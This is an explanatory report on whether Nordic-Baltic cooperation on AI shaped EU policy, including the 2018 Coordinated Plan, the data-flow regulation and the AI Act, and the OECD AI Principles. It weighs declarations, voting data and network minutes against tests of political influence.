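# The influence of Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation on EU and international AI policy

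## What is Nordic-Baltic cooperation on AI, and what would show that it had influence?

Nordic-Baltic cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) is joint work by the governments of Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden on how their societies use AI and how the law should treat it. It grew out of a wider programme on digital public services and online trade. The region's digital ministers first met as a group in Oslo in 2017, and in May 2018 they signed a declaration on AI. They have since renewed their common goals twice, funded joint projects and set up NoBaReg, a network of officials who follow EU digital rules. In November 2026 they adopted a statement on digital sovereignty, and Norway announced that the safety of the most advanced AI models would be its main priority as chair in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI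 safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

The eight countries together have about 34 million inhabitants, and many of the rules for their digital markets come from the European Union (EU). Their ministers have said from the start that they want a say in those rules. Whether they got a say in the EU's AI Act of 2024, or in international texts such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), depends partly on which negotiations they have access to and partly on what one accepts as evidence.

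### The countries and their common bodies

The governments cooperate in two settings with overlapping membership. The older one is the Nordic Council of Ministers, the official body for cooperation between the five Nordic governments and the autonomous areas of the Faroe Islands, Greenland and Åland. It dates from 1971 and, despite its name, consists of several councils, as the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health explains in *Nordic Council of Ministers for Digitalisation (MR-Digital)*. It has a secretariat in Copenhagen. The Baltic states are not members, but it opened offices in their capitals in 1991, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

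The Baltic governments do have seats on the ministerial council for digitalisation, MR-DIGITAL, which the Nordic side created on 22 June 2017. Its eleven members are one minister from each of the eight countries and each of the three autonomous areas. The Nordic Council of Ministers first gave it a temporary mandate, to 2024, and its current programme runs to 2030. Individual countries carry out the projects, and the secretariat coordinates them.

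The second setting is the Nordic-Baltic Eight (NB8), in which leaders, ministers and officials of the eight countries meet informally. The foreign ministers first met in Copenhagen in December 1990, and the format has been called NB8 since 2000. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Nordic-Baltic cooperation (NB8)*, counts several dozen meetings in a typical year. NB8 has no permanent secretariat; one country coordinates it each year. According to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Estonia, the coordinator for 2026, wanted to make NB8 the main place where the eight align their positions on international questions, and named digital issues among its priorities.

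| | Nordic Council of Ministers | MR-DIGITAL | NB8 | Vote in the EU Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, Sweden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norway, Iceland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faroe Islands, Greenland, Åland | Yes | Yes | No | No vote of their own |

### Where the eight can affect EU law

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The proposal then needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the EU Council), where ministers of the 27 member states sit. The EU Council's guide, *The ordinary legislative procedure*, describes the stages. A working party of national experts discusses the technical points, and the member states' ambassadors, in a committee called Coreper, discuss the more political ones. Ministers may then adopt a "general approach",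 a political agreement that gives Parliament an idea of the EU Council's position. Representatives of Parliament, the EU Council and the Commission look for a compromise in informal meetings called trilogues. The country holding the EU Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the member states in these meetings. Parliament and the EU Council must both formally approve the result.

A regional group can intervene at several of these points. Before the Commission publishes a proposal, governments can send it a non-paper, which is an informal position paper, or argue their case through experts. Once the proposal is out, governments that have agreed beforehand can have several delegations ask for the same amendment. A speaker presenting for the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association of public-affairs professionals, called the presidency the "power broker" and stressed that negotiators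 work under strict instructions from their capitals. Coordination is therefore most useful before those instructions go out, because delegates have little room to accommodate a neighbour afterwards.

Six of the eight countries vote in the EU Council, but together they have only about 6% of the EU's population. Most laws proposed by the Commission need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, and blocking one takes at least four states representing more than 35%. The six cannot pass or block such a law by themselves, so they have to persuade other states, get involved early, or use the Council presidency when one of them holds it.

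Norway and Iceland have no vote on EU laws. With Liechtenstein, they belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's internal market to three countries outside the EU and obliges them to adopt the legislation that goes with it. *Law-making in the EEA* (Sloboda, 2024) explains that they have no representation in the Commission, the Council or Parliament, and no access to trilogues. They can contribute earlier, when the Commission drafts a law in a field that the EEA covers, because it must informally seek advice from their experts in the same way as from those of member states. They can also submit joint written comments and, according to a note by the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association, EFTA (2023), lend national experts to the Commission for two to four years. In *Decision shaping*, EFTA accepts that its EEA members have "little influence on the decision-making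 phase".

After the EU adopts an act, a joint committee of the two sides decides on incorporating it into the EEA Agreement, and Norway and Iceland write it into national law where necessary. The committee incorporated 245 acts between 1 January and 18 May 2026, and 595 were waiting on 8 April, according to the EEA Council's *Progress Report by the EEA Joint Committee* (2026). Iceland will stay in this position for the time being because its voters rejected new talks on joining the EU by 52.8% to 47.2% in August 2026, as ABC News (2026) reported in *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations*.

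The cooperation could be more useful to Norway and Iceland than to the other six countries, because these two are outside the EU. A Norwegian minister who convinces Danish and Swedish colleagues in MR-DIGITAL may gain two advocates in EU negotiations that Norway cannot join. Sloboda argues that countries outside the EU have a better chance of influence when negotiators resolve more questions in the preparatory stage and leave fewer for the trilogues.

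### What the ministers promised

The ministers adopted their founding declaration at the Oslo meeting in 2017, and the Nordic Council of Ministers published it as *The Nordic-Baltic region: a digital frontrunner*. The signatories, from the eight countries and the Faroe Islands, set three goals: public digital services that work across borders, more competitive businesses, and a better-functioning digital single market in the region. The third goal echoed the EU's Digital Single Market, a 2010s programme to remove national barriers to online trade, services and data. Much of the declaration's detail concerned electronic identification, data exchange and 5G networks, and AI did not appear in the text.

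Under the third goal, the ministers undertook to strengthen the region's voice in the EU and the EEA by exchanging ideas and developing analysis on selected issues, with "a particular focus on the early legislative phase" and on how countries put EU law into practice. The early phase was a sensible choice because it is the only stage at which all eight countries have some access, including Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU. But the ministers set out no procedure for agreeing common positions, which would go much further than exchanging ideas. They asked the Nordic Council of Ministers to help draw up a plan, with different countries leading on different issues.

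A year later, on 14 May 2018, ministers from the same governments and from Åland signed a separate text on AI in Stockholm, *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region*, again published by the Nordic Council of Ministers. They opened with a claim from a 2016 report by the consultancy Accenture that widespread use of AI could double long-term growth potential. They also welcomed the Commission's communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* and backed a declaration on AI cooperation by 24 EU member states and Norway. Both dated from April 2018, so the EU had begun its own work on AI before the region had a joint position.

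Five of the seven commitments that followed mainly concerned work among the signatories. The signatories would improve skills so that more authorities, companies and organisations could use AI, and widen access to data to improve services for citizens and businesses. They would develop ethical and transparent guidelines, standards, principles and values on when and how to use AI. They would aim for infrastructure, hardware, software and data based on common standards, so that systems work together and protect privacy and security. They would also run the collaboration through the Nordic Council of Ministers.

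The other two matter most for policy outside the region. The ministers committed themselves to ensuring that AI "gets a prominent place in the European discussion" and in the initiatives of the Digital Single Market, and to "avoiding unnecessary regulation" in a rapidly developing field. Neither is easy to check. AI already had a fairly prominent place in the European discussion, as the two EU texts the ministers cited show. No government favours unnecessary regulation, and the signatories gave no criterion for deciding which rules were necessary, so a government that wanted no AI law could have signed alongside one that wanted a strict but narrow law.

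Sweden took the lead on the follow-up. The government's press release, *Sweden to lead AI cooperation in Nordic-Baltic region*, listed the work on skills, data, ethics and standards but left out the commitments on the European discussion and on regulation. This suggests that the Swedish government put the practical work first, though a press release is weak evidence of priorities.

The next declaration, Digital North 2.0, followed on 1 October 2020 and covered 2021 to 2024. Its three goals were cross-border digital services, green growth through better use of data, and Nordic-Baltic leadership on digital transformation in the EU, the EEA and the world. *Towards a green digital future together* (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2020) gives 5G testing as its example of the leadership goal. The ministers' *Nordic-Baltic Co-operation Programme for Digitalisation 2025–2030* (2024) is worded more ambitiously.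 It covers cooperation on developing EU rules as well as implementing them, and influencing the policies and guidelines of global forums. In 2025, national AI organisations founded a regional centre, New Nordics AI, which Latvia joined in 2026 (Šimonytė, *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network*, 2026).

### Telling influence from agreement

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Andreas Dür, 2008) discusses three methods that political scientists use to work out whose lobbying changed an EU law. In process tracing, a researcher uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps between a group's demand and the final decision. This can reveal a causal link, but it requires good access and suits only a few cases at a time. In the attributed influence method, the researcher asks participants or informed observers who mattered. This is quick, but participants may overstate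 their influence out of vanity or understate it for tactical reasons. In the preference attainment method, the researcher compares the outcome with what each party wanted. This works for many laws at once and can detect influence through channels nobody observed, but it doesn't explain why an outcome matches a party's preference.

A group's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so the distance between its wishes and the result does not measure influence. Suppose a law's strictness is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The Commission proposes 70, the Nordic-Baltic governments want 50, and the final law is set at 50. By preference attainment this is a complete success, but if France, Germany and a dozen others also wanted 50 and would have secured it anyway, the region had no influence. If the law is instead set at 65, and would have stayed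 at 70 without the region's efforts, the region moved it by five points despite the poor match. The political philosopher Brian Barry made a related distinction between power and luck, pointing out that some people get what they want because others happen to want it too.

Small, like-minded, market-friendly states are especially likely to be lucky in this sense, because they often want what a larger coalition wants. Four tests help to separate the two:

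1. The region's governments took their joint position before the EU or international negotiators settled theirs.
2. The content of that position appears in the outcome, or the outcome moved towards it.
3. Documents or participants credit the region's governments with the change.
4. The outcome was unlikely without them.

The first test is easy to apply and mainly rules claims out, since a declaration cannot have influenced a text that negotiators had already finished. The date of signature is not always the right one to use, however, because governments may have shared a draft or met privately before they published their position. The second test depends on how specific the content is. Many European governments could have written a call for ethical guidelines in 2018, so finding ethical guidelines in a later text is weak evidence of where they came from. An unusual definition or exemption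 that appeared first in a Nordic-Baltic paper and then in the law would be much stronger evidence.

Ministers and secretariats have reason to praise their own cooperation, so credit from a Commission official or an opponent is stronger evidence than the region's own annual report. The fourth test matters most and is the hardest to pass, because nobody can observe how the negotiation would have gone without the cooperation. Researchers can still check whether other governments already held the same view, whether any of them shifted after the region stated its position, and whether the deal needed the region's votes or a presidency that one of its members held.

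All four apply to positions that the governments took together. Denmark or Estonia may have influenced a law alone, or through the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced EU states that includes several Nordic and Baltic countries and others from outside the region. That would count as influence by the Nordic-Baltic cooperation only if the position had started in that cooperation.

Governments seldom publish the instructions they send to their delegates, and trilogues take place behind closed doors. If no document links the region to an outcome, it is therefore usually fair to conclude only that nobody has shown influence, rather than that there was none. But the record can count against a claim of influence if the outcome came before the regional action said to have caused it, or if the region's governments disagreed among themselves.

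## Did the cooperation shape the Digital Single Market debate or the OECD AI Principles?

### What came first in the EU

EU leaders asked for a common approach to AI almost seven months before the Nordic-Baltic ministers signed their AI declaration. The request followed a summit in Tallinn on 29 September 2017, which Estonia organised while it held the EU Council presidency. In his conclusions from the summit, Estonia's prime minister, Jüri Ratas, called for industry to take up AI faster (Council of the EU, *Tallinn Digital Summit (29 September 2017)*, 2017). He also wanted the EU to have the best rules in the world on access to data, partly to help companies develop AI. On 19 October the EU's heads of state and government, meeting as the European Council (2017), called these conclusions an "excellent basis" for further work and invited the Commission to present a European approach to AI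 by early 2018.

On 10 April 2018, Norway and 24 EU member states signed *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They agreed to strengthen Europe's capacity in AI, deal with its effects on work and education, and ensure an adequate legal and ethical framework. All six Nordic-Baltic members of the EU signed, but Iceland did not. On 25 April, the European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), a strategy that had much the same three aims and proposed a coordinated plan by the end of the year. The Nordic-Baltic ministers welcomed both texts when they signed their own declaration in Stockholm on 14 May.

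The declaration therefore cannot have put AI on the EU's agenda. Estonia has a better claim, because the Commission, which is outside the region, wrote in December 2018 that AI had been high on the EU Council's agenda since the Tallinn summit. But that is credit for Estonia's presidency rather than for the regional cooperation, since the region had not yet published a position on AI that Estonia could promote.

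The declaration could still have affected the EU's coordinated plan. In June 2018 the European Council invited the Commission to draw up the plan with the member states (Council of the EU, 2019). Officials from the member states, Norway and Switzerland worked on it with the Commission from June to November. Seven of the eight Nordic-Baltic governments could therefore take part in the drafting, which began weeks after their ministers had agreed on a list of common aims.

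### The declaration and the EU's Coordinated Plan

The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) appeared on 7 December and mainly covered 2019 and 2020. The table compares it with the seven Nordic-Baltic commitments and with the April declaration that seven of the eight countries had already signed.

| Nordic-Baltic commitment, May 2018 | In the April 2018 declaration? | In the Coordinated Plan, December 2018? |
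|---|---|---|
| Skills, so that more organisations can use AI | Yes: retraining, and AI for small firms and public bodies | Yes: skills in national AI strategies, and a proposed €700 million for advanced digital skills after 2020 |
| Access to data for better services | Yes: more public-sector data | Yes: a common European data space, and public datasets suitable for training AI |
| Ethical guidelines, principles and values | Partly: an exchange of views on ethics | Yes: guidelines from a Commission expert group, due in March 2019 |
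| Common standards, so that systems work together | No | Yes: compatible data formats and software interfaces |
| A prominent place for AI in the Digital Single Market | In general terms | Yes: AI in Europe depends on completing the Digital Single Market |
| No unnecessary regulation | No: an "adequate" legal framework | Partly: a check on whether existing law suits AI, and test environments with lighter rules |
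| Collaboration through the Nordic Council of Ministers | No | No |

Six of the seven commitments have some counterpart in the plan. The April declaration already covered four of those six at least in part, so only the other two, standards and regulation, could be specifically Nordic-Baltic contributions.

On standards, the Commission wanted software interfaces based on the European Interoperability Framework, an EU scheme for connecting public administrations' systems. The framework was older than the Stockholm declaration, and the Commission had already cited its revision in 2017. On regulation, the Commission encouraged governments to set up regulatory sandboxes by the end of 2020. In a sandbox, companies can test products while a regulator relaxes some rules. Nordic-Baltic ministers had not asked for sandboxes in Stockholm, though their governments may well have liked the idea. The Commission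 also promised a report by mid-2019 on gaps in the safety and liability rules, so it had not ruled out new legislation.

Large parts of the plan also had no counterpart in the Nordic-Baltic text. It included money for networks of AI research centres and for digital innovation hubs, which are local centres that help small firms and public bodies adopt technology. The April signatories had agreed to support both. The Commission named the April declaration as a basis for the plan and did not mention the Stockholm declaration. On this evidence, the plan developed from the April declaration and the Commission's own strategy.

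Individual Nordic countries may have had more influence than the cooperation did. Only five member states had a dedicated AI strategy by December 2018, and two of them were Finland and Sweden. Their officials could draw on finished national strategies when most governments were still writing theirs, and this may have helped them in the drafting.

### Data localisation, the strongest case

A data localisation rule requires an organisation to store or process data in a particular country. A company that operates in several countries with such rules may have to pay for storage in each. In their 2017 declaration, the Nordic-Baltic ministers promised to work together to abolish "unjustified" rules of this kind. Estonia took over the presidency of the EU Council a few months later, made the free flow of data a priority and ran the Council's negotiations. In November 2018, the EU adopted the Free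 Flow of Non-Personal Data Regulation, which bans localisation rules for data that are not about identifiable people unless public security justifies them.

However, the campaign for the law began before the declaration. The Commission announced an initiative on the free flow of data in its 2015 Digital Single Market strategy. A letter on the subject from EuroISPA, an association of internet service providers, cites a joint letter by 14 governments ahead of EU Council meetings in May 2016. All six Nordic-Baltic member states were among the 14.

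By December 2016 the initiative had stalled, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2016), which represents technology companies. On 2 December, 14 governments circulated a non-paper to get it moving. The Polish version, gov.pl's *Stanowisko w sprawie inicjatywy swobodnego przepływu danych* (2016), names Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden as supporters. Finland was missing. The other nine included the United Kingdom, Poland and the Netherlands. They wanted the following:

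- a general ban on localisation rules, which would also cover public procurement where appropriate
- exceptions only where a narrowly defined public interest, such as public security, made them absolutely necessary
- the same definitions and interpretation throughout the EU
- freedom for governments to restrict data flows for national security

They cited an estimate that removing the existing rules would add as much as €8 billion a year to the EU's economy, or about 0.06% of its output.

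Most of the Nordic-Baltic governments had been pressing for a law for about a year when their ministers signed the declaration in April 2017. The declaration came before the European Commission's proposal and may have added a little pressure. The Commission's 2017 impact assessment listed those who had pushed for the law: 16 heads of state and government in December 2016, a group of members of the European Parliament in April 2017, and ministers of 15 member states in May 2017. It also noted the Estonian presidency's interest but did not list the Nordic-Baltic declaration.

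The Commission added that some reluctant governments had moved towards support after "structured dialogues". These were three collective meetings and 16 bilateral discussions it held with member states between February and May 2017. This suggests that talks with the Commission, rather than Nordic-Baltic cooperation, influenced those governments.

Estonia's own contribution is easier to see. In July 2017 it hosted an informal meeting at which ministers agreed that removing obstacles to data flows was important. Agence Europe's *Member states acknowledge importance of ending unjustified data localisation obligations* warned that this "relative consensus" could break down over technical and legal questions. In October the European Council set June 2018 as the target for a deal with Parliament on the data-flow law. In mid-December several governments were still trying to narrow the law or widen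 its exemptions, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2017). But on 20 December, days before Estonia's presidency ended, the member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position, according to EUbusiness' *Talks set to remove barriers to free flow of data in Europe* (2017).

A majority of governments wanted a law, so it would probably have passed under another presidency, though perhaps later or with more exemptions. Estonia can reasonably claim to have sped it up. Little of that credit belongs to the regional cooperation, because Estonia joined the campaign in 2016, before the region's digital ministers first met as a group. Norway and Iceland had no vote, and no known document shows the eight governments agreeing on amendments or a common negotiating position.

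The law may not have changed much in practice. NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025), which includes notes from a June 2025 meeting of the network, reports a wide perception that the regulation had "minimal tangible effect" because many member states had removed their localisation rules before the EU adopted it. This fits the 2016 non-paper, whose supporters noted that several of them had already cut their own rules of this kind.

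NoBaReg's view reflects officials' perceptions and is not supported by figures. Its members also work for governments that had relatively little to change, and the law may have mattered more elsewhere. A ban can stop governments from introducing new restrictions, which is hard to observe, and some may have dropped old ones because they expected a law. The European Commission (2025) evidently still sees a use for the ban, since its Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would repeal most of the regulation but keep the ban on localisation rules. The EU Council agreed on its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

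### Who wrote the OECD AI Principles?

The OECD began its policy work on AI with a forum in 2016 and held an international conference the following year. In May 2018, the month of the Stockholm declaration, its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group to work out principles for trustworthy AI. According to the background section of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the principles, the group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee based its draft on the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting in March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May.

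The Nordic-Baltic declaration was thus early enough to influence the principles, but the region had few people in the expert group. Three of the 55 members listed by the OECD represented Nordic-Baltic governments: one official each from the Danish Business Authority, Finland's economy ministry and Sweden's enterprise ministry. Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Norway had none. South Korea alone had three, including the chair. The Danish, Finnish and Swedish members did not moderate the subgroup on the definition of AI or the one on the life cycle of AI systems.

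The Swedish official is the most plausible link between the two texts. She worked in her ministry's division for digital development, and Sweden was leading the follow-up to the Nordic-Baltic declaration. She could have brought the region's priorities into the group, but no known document shows that she did. All eight countries were OECD members by the time the committee discussed the draft, so those without an expert in the group could still comment then. The OECD's account of the drafting does not identify who proposed which wording.

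EU members also had a reason to follow a wider European line. The Commission had two officials in the expert group. While the group was still meeting, the Commission published the Coordinated Plan, in which it asked member states to align their international work on AI so that the EU could "speak with one voice".

### How similar are the texts?

The OECD principles apply to everyone who develops or uses AI. There are five, given here as revised in 2024:

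1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Respect for human rights, democratic values (among them fairness and privacy) and the rule of law.
3. Transparency and explainability.
4. Robustness, security and safety.
5. Accountability.

The Nordic-Baltic ministers had raised some of these points. They wanted AI to "serve humans better" and its infrastructure to protect privacy and security. But they did not mention human rights, the rule of law, accountability or people's ability to understand an AI system's output. They used the word "transparent" to describe guidelines on AI, whereas the OECD principle on transparency is about what people can find out about the systems themselves.

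The April 2018 declaration is closer to the OECD AI Principles. Its signatories named fundamental rights, privacy, transparency, accountability and safety, and agreed that people should remain at the centre of decisions about AI. This makes it a more plausible European source for the principles, although these ideas are too general to show that one text came from the other.

The OECD text also contains five recommendations to governments, on research, the conditions for developing AI, policy, skills and international cooperation. These overlap more with the Nordic-Baltic commitments, especially on skills, but the match is again too general to identify a source. In the preamble, the OECD countries acknowledged work on AI in other international forums without naming any.

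### An entry in a database

The declaration appears in the OECD's online database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. A national contact point added the OECD's entry, *Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region* (2025), on 9 July 2025, more than six years after ministers adopted the AI Principles. The entry gives 2018 as the start year, but this doesn't show that the OECD had the text when it drafted the principles.

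Governments can add and update their own entries in the database, so a listing shows only that an official reported the policy. The database categorizes the declaration as a national initiative, although it was a joint one. The OECD's *AI in Denmark* page also lists it among Danish AI policies. Neither page has information on whether the declaration affected the OECD's work.

The OECD principles could also have influenced the region later, but they did not yet exist in May 2018. A later overview of Nordic work on AI by NordForsk, a Nordic research funding body, cites the 2018 declaration and describes several projects on ethical AI, but does not mention the OECD. This is only one text, and the eight governments may be following the principles individually as OECD members. No known document directly links the declaration and the principles in either direction.

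## Do the governments agree positions before EU Council meetings, and did this affect the AI Act?

The six Nordic and Baltic members of the EU regularly consult one another before EU meetings, but they are not required to agree, and there is little sign that they negotiated the AI Act as a group. They can coordinate in political meetings before EU Council sessions, in the officials' network NoBaReg, or in wider coalitions such as D9+. The clearest joint position on the AI Act is a paper that five of the six signed with nine governments from outside the region in October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the law.

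### Why the six need allies

At the start of 2025, the six Nordic-Baltic EU members had about 28 million of the EU's 450 million inhabitants. Passing a law requires at least 15 states with 65% of the population (about 293 million), so the six would need at least nine others. They could block a law with partners that brought their combined population above 35% (about 158 million), or with any seven other states, since that would leave only 14 in favour.

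| Group | States | Share of EU population (2025) | Could block a law? | Could pass a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six | 6 | 6% | No | No |
| The six, Ireland and the Netherlands | 8 | 11% | No | No |
| The six, Germany and the Netherlands | 8 | 29% | No | No |
| The six, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland | 9 | 37% | Yes | No |
| All signatories of the October 2020 paper | 14 | 53% | Yes | No |
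| Signatories from outside the region only | 9 | 47% | Yes | No |
| All signatories and Germany | 15 | 71% | Yes | Yes |

Even with Germany and the Netherlands on their side, the six could not block a law. Cooperation can help them, but mostly before the vote. Ruse (2012), a political scientist who studies regional coalitions in the EU Council, describes three ways such a group can strengthen its members' bargaining position. Members can share what they know about other governments' positions and test their own in private. They can pool their experts, which helps with technical laws. They can also develop arguments that opponents find hard to reject in public. She expects these methods to work better the closer the members' initial preferences are.

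Ruse (2014) later applied the idea to the six in negotiations on the EU's Baltic Sea strategy, justice and home affairs, and climate policy. She concluded that talking beforehand increased their bargaining power, but that their interests differed too much for them to be a permanent bloc. None of her cases was about digital policy.

### Meetings before EU Council sessions

*The Nordic-Baltic Region in the EU* (Kuusik and Raik, 2018) gives the best description of these meetings, based on interviews with diplomats at the six countries' missions in Brussels. The six leaders routinely had breakfast together before European Council meetings, and their foreign ministers met before their own EU Council sessions. A government with a new initiative usually raised it among the six first, to find out where the others stood and what they could not accept. No government had to agree or take part. The group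 sometimes invited other countries, often the Netherlands or Ireland.

The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Co-operation among Baltic and Nordic countries* also mentions regular meetings of ministers for European affairs. Neither account mentions digital ministers, who handled the AI Act, but they may well have met too, since both accounts concentrate on leaders and foreign ministers. Officials can also discuss their positions without a formal meeting.

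MR-DIGITAL, the regional council of digital ministers, would be an obvious place to prepare for EU negotiations, but neither of the two meetings described here, a small sample, looks like preparation for a vote. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Agenda HNG Digital meeting #3* (2024), for the senior officials who work under the council, has no item on positions for the EU Council. The officials were to discuss their work plan, cloud computing, the follow-up to a regional forum on AI and the future of NoBaReg. In Tampere on 6 November 2025, the ministers were due to approve a declaration on the EU Digital Identity Wallet, according to the Latvian Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development (2025). However, the EU had already adopted the law on the wallet, and the declaration was about developing the wallet in the region.

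There is better evidence that the six work together in the EU Council generally. *Cooperation in the Council of the EU* (Johansson, Larsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from autumn 2021, a few months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. National representatives in 11 Council committees and working parties named the states they most often cooperated with to develop a common position. Of the 297 representatives sampled, 75% responded. Sweden came fourth and Denmark fifth, behind Germany, France and the Netherlands, and the other four were eighth to eleventh.

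These are high positions for small countries, although some of the mentions probably came from their neighbours within the six. The survey covered the ambassadors' committees but not the telecommunications working party, which went through the text of the AI Act. It also measured contact rather than success. Johansson and colleagues consider being a sought-after partner an asset that can lead to influence but does not do so automatically.

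Voting records give only limited evidence of whether the six Nordic and Baltic EU members agree positions beforehand, because bargaining is over by the time ministers vote, and governments that never spoke to each other can still vote the same way. In a master's thesis, *The Regionality of the Nordic-Baltic Six*, Löser (2023) found that the six voted the same way in 85.8% of 677 EU Council votes between 2016 and 2022. But in 407 of the 677, every EU government voted in favour. In the other 270, the six voted together 174 times (64%). Denmark voted against or abstained most often, 67 times, compared with 15 for Sweden. The six were more united on telecommunications, where they differed in about one vote in 16.

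### NoBaReg and the AI Act

NoBaReg began as a Norwegian idea. Norway's digitalisation agency applied for the funding, and the Nordic side approved the project in April 2022. Norway has no vote in the EU Council, so it had good reason to want such a forum.

The officials agreed on their rules at their first meeting, in Oslo on 9 November 2022. They recognised that the group was "not a political network" and that members did not necessarily speak for their governments, according to NoBaReg's *Agenda* (2022). Participants could share documents or other information outside the group only if all of them consented. This made it easier to speak freely but also gave each government a veto over any joint paper.

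At the same meeting they set aside the AI Act and the Data Act, a law on access to data, because the EU had not yet adopted either, and chose to concentrate on the Data Governance Act, which was already law. This was sensible for officials who had to put EU rules into practice, but it left little room to influence the AI Act. Less than four weeks later, on 6 December 2022, EU ministers settled the EU Council's negotiating position on the AI Act. In June 2023, the month in which the EU Council and Parliament opened their trilogues on the Act, NoBaReg (2023) compared how Finland and Sweden were implementing the Data Governance Act.

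The network took up the AI Act in Helsinki in March 2024, three months after negotiators reached a political deal. NoBaReg's *Agenda* (2024) describes a workshop about which national bodies should supervise compliance with the law. Some members doubted that data protection authorities were the right choice, because these authorities might be too inclined to approve or reject systems rather than help companies innovate.

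A Commission official joined them to answer questions about regulatory sandboxes for AI. The members asked whether a sandbox had to offer exemptions from the law, and what protection companies would have. The official said that companies following the regulator's guidance would be safe from administrative fines but not from civil liability. Common rules for sandboxes were still to come, and Norway was already in the Commission's working group on them. This gave the region a chance to influence the details, although the minutes record no joint proposal.

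According to NoBaReg's *Agenda* (2024), an adviser from the Nordic Council of Ministers told the network in June 2024 that the Council had no "defined home" for AI. By April 2025, AI was outside the network's mandate. Estonia nevertheless asked whether the members could cooperate on AI sandboxes, and the coordinators promised to look for ways to support this, possibly through the Nordic Council of Ministers.

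NoBaReg came closer to lobbying on data laws. At its April 2025 meeting, it agreed to coordinate national input to the Commission's evaluation of three of these laws and to consider joint feedback. In June the members saw coordination as a way of "conveying consistent messages to the Commission". The digital ministers had promised this kind of early influence in 2017.

They also discussed the Cloud and AI Development Act, a planned EU law to expand Europe's cloud services and computing capacity. The June notes describe scepticism about heavy regulation and direct subsidies, and a preference for making it easier for customers to change provider. Eight months later, in Riga, the network discussed a Danish non-paper on the same law. According to the summary in NoBaReg's *Agenda* (2026), Denmark wanted strict sovereignty requirements only where the risks were high, and otherwise an open market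 in which customers could switch easily.

The two arguments are similar. Denmark may have drawn on the network's discussions, but its officials coordinated the network in 2025 and 2026 and could just as well have brought the Danish view into those discussions. The summary of the Riga meeting records no endorsement of the non-paper by the other governments, and it includes criticism of the Danish proposal that the new law go further on switching without overlapping with the Data Act. It is therefore safer to treat the non-paper as Denmark's own initiative.

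The network's project leader explained in June 2024 that the minutes were less detailed than the discussions so that members could speak freely. Officials could therefore have taken an agreed position home without anyone writing it down, so gaps in these minutes are only weak evidence that they didn't. Latvia was due to take over the coordination on 1 November 2026 and had already presented its priorities in Riga.

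### The October 2020 non-paper

Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Sweden belong to D9+, the informal group of digitally advanced EU states, but Latvia and Lithuania do not. Such a group suits countries that choose their partners by subject. Estonia, for example, treats the Nordic-Baltic countries as its closest friends but is flexible about building coalitions on particular issues, according to *Estonia's Partners in the EU Coalition Machinery* (Janning and Raik, 2020).

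Denmark and 13 other EU member states signed *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. Most of them belonged to D9+, though they did not sign in its name. Five were Nordic-Baltic countries: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Sweden. The others were Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Denmark comes first in a list that is otherwise roughly alphabetical, which suggests that it led the initiative. Lithuania did not sign, but this doesn't prove that it disagreed.

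The region's digital ministers also adopted their Digital North 2.0 declaration in October 2020, but the non-paper does not mention it or Nordic-Baltic cooperation.

The 14 governments accepted new legislation on AI where existing rules left a gap, but wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They thought the Commission would put too many systems in that category if it looked only at the sector and the use, and asked it to consider how serious a harm would be and how likely it was. For other AI, they preferred voluntary measures, such as a European label for trustworthy systems. They also wanted new requirements not to duplicate existing law.

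The Commission had published its first ideas in a white paper in February 2020, so a request that matches the final law may have matched the Commission's plans from the start.

| Request, October 2020 | White paper, February 2020 | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Adopted AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High risk not decided by sector and use alone | No: mainly sector and use | Largely no: a list of uses, and safety components of certain products | Partly: the list remains, but some listed systems are exempt |
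| Risk judged by severity and probability | In part | Yes, when adding uses to the list | Yes, in the definition of risk |
| A clear definition of AI | Recognised the need | A broad list of techniques | A narrower definition, based on a system's ability to infer |
| A voluntary European label | Yes, for AI that is not high-risk | No: voluntary codes of conduct | No: voluntary codes of conduct |

The governments were most specific about the label, but they had the least success with it. The Commission had suggested a label itself and then dropped the idea. The AI Act judges risk by severity and probability, but this is standard in EU product safety law, so it is weak evidence of the governments' influence. The final law also includes obligations for general-purpose AI models, which neither the non-paper nor the 2021 proposal covered.

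The exemption moved the law towards what the 14 governments had asked for. A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people are never exempt. The 2021 proposal had no such exemption. The EU Council added a version to its position in December 2022, Parliament wanted its own version, and the negotiators combined the two.

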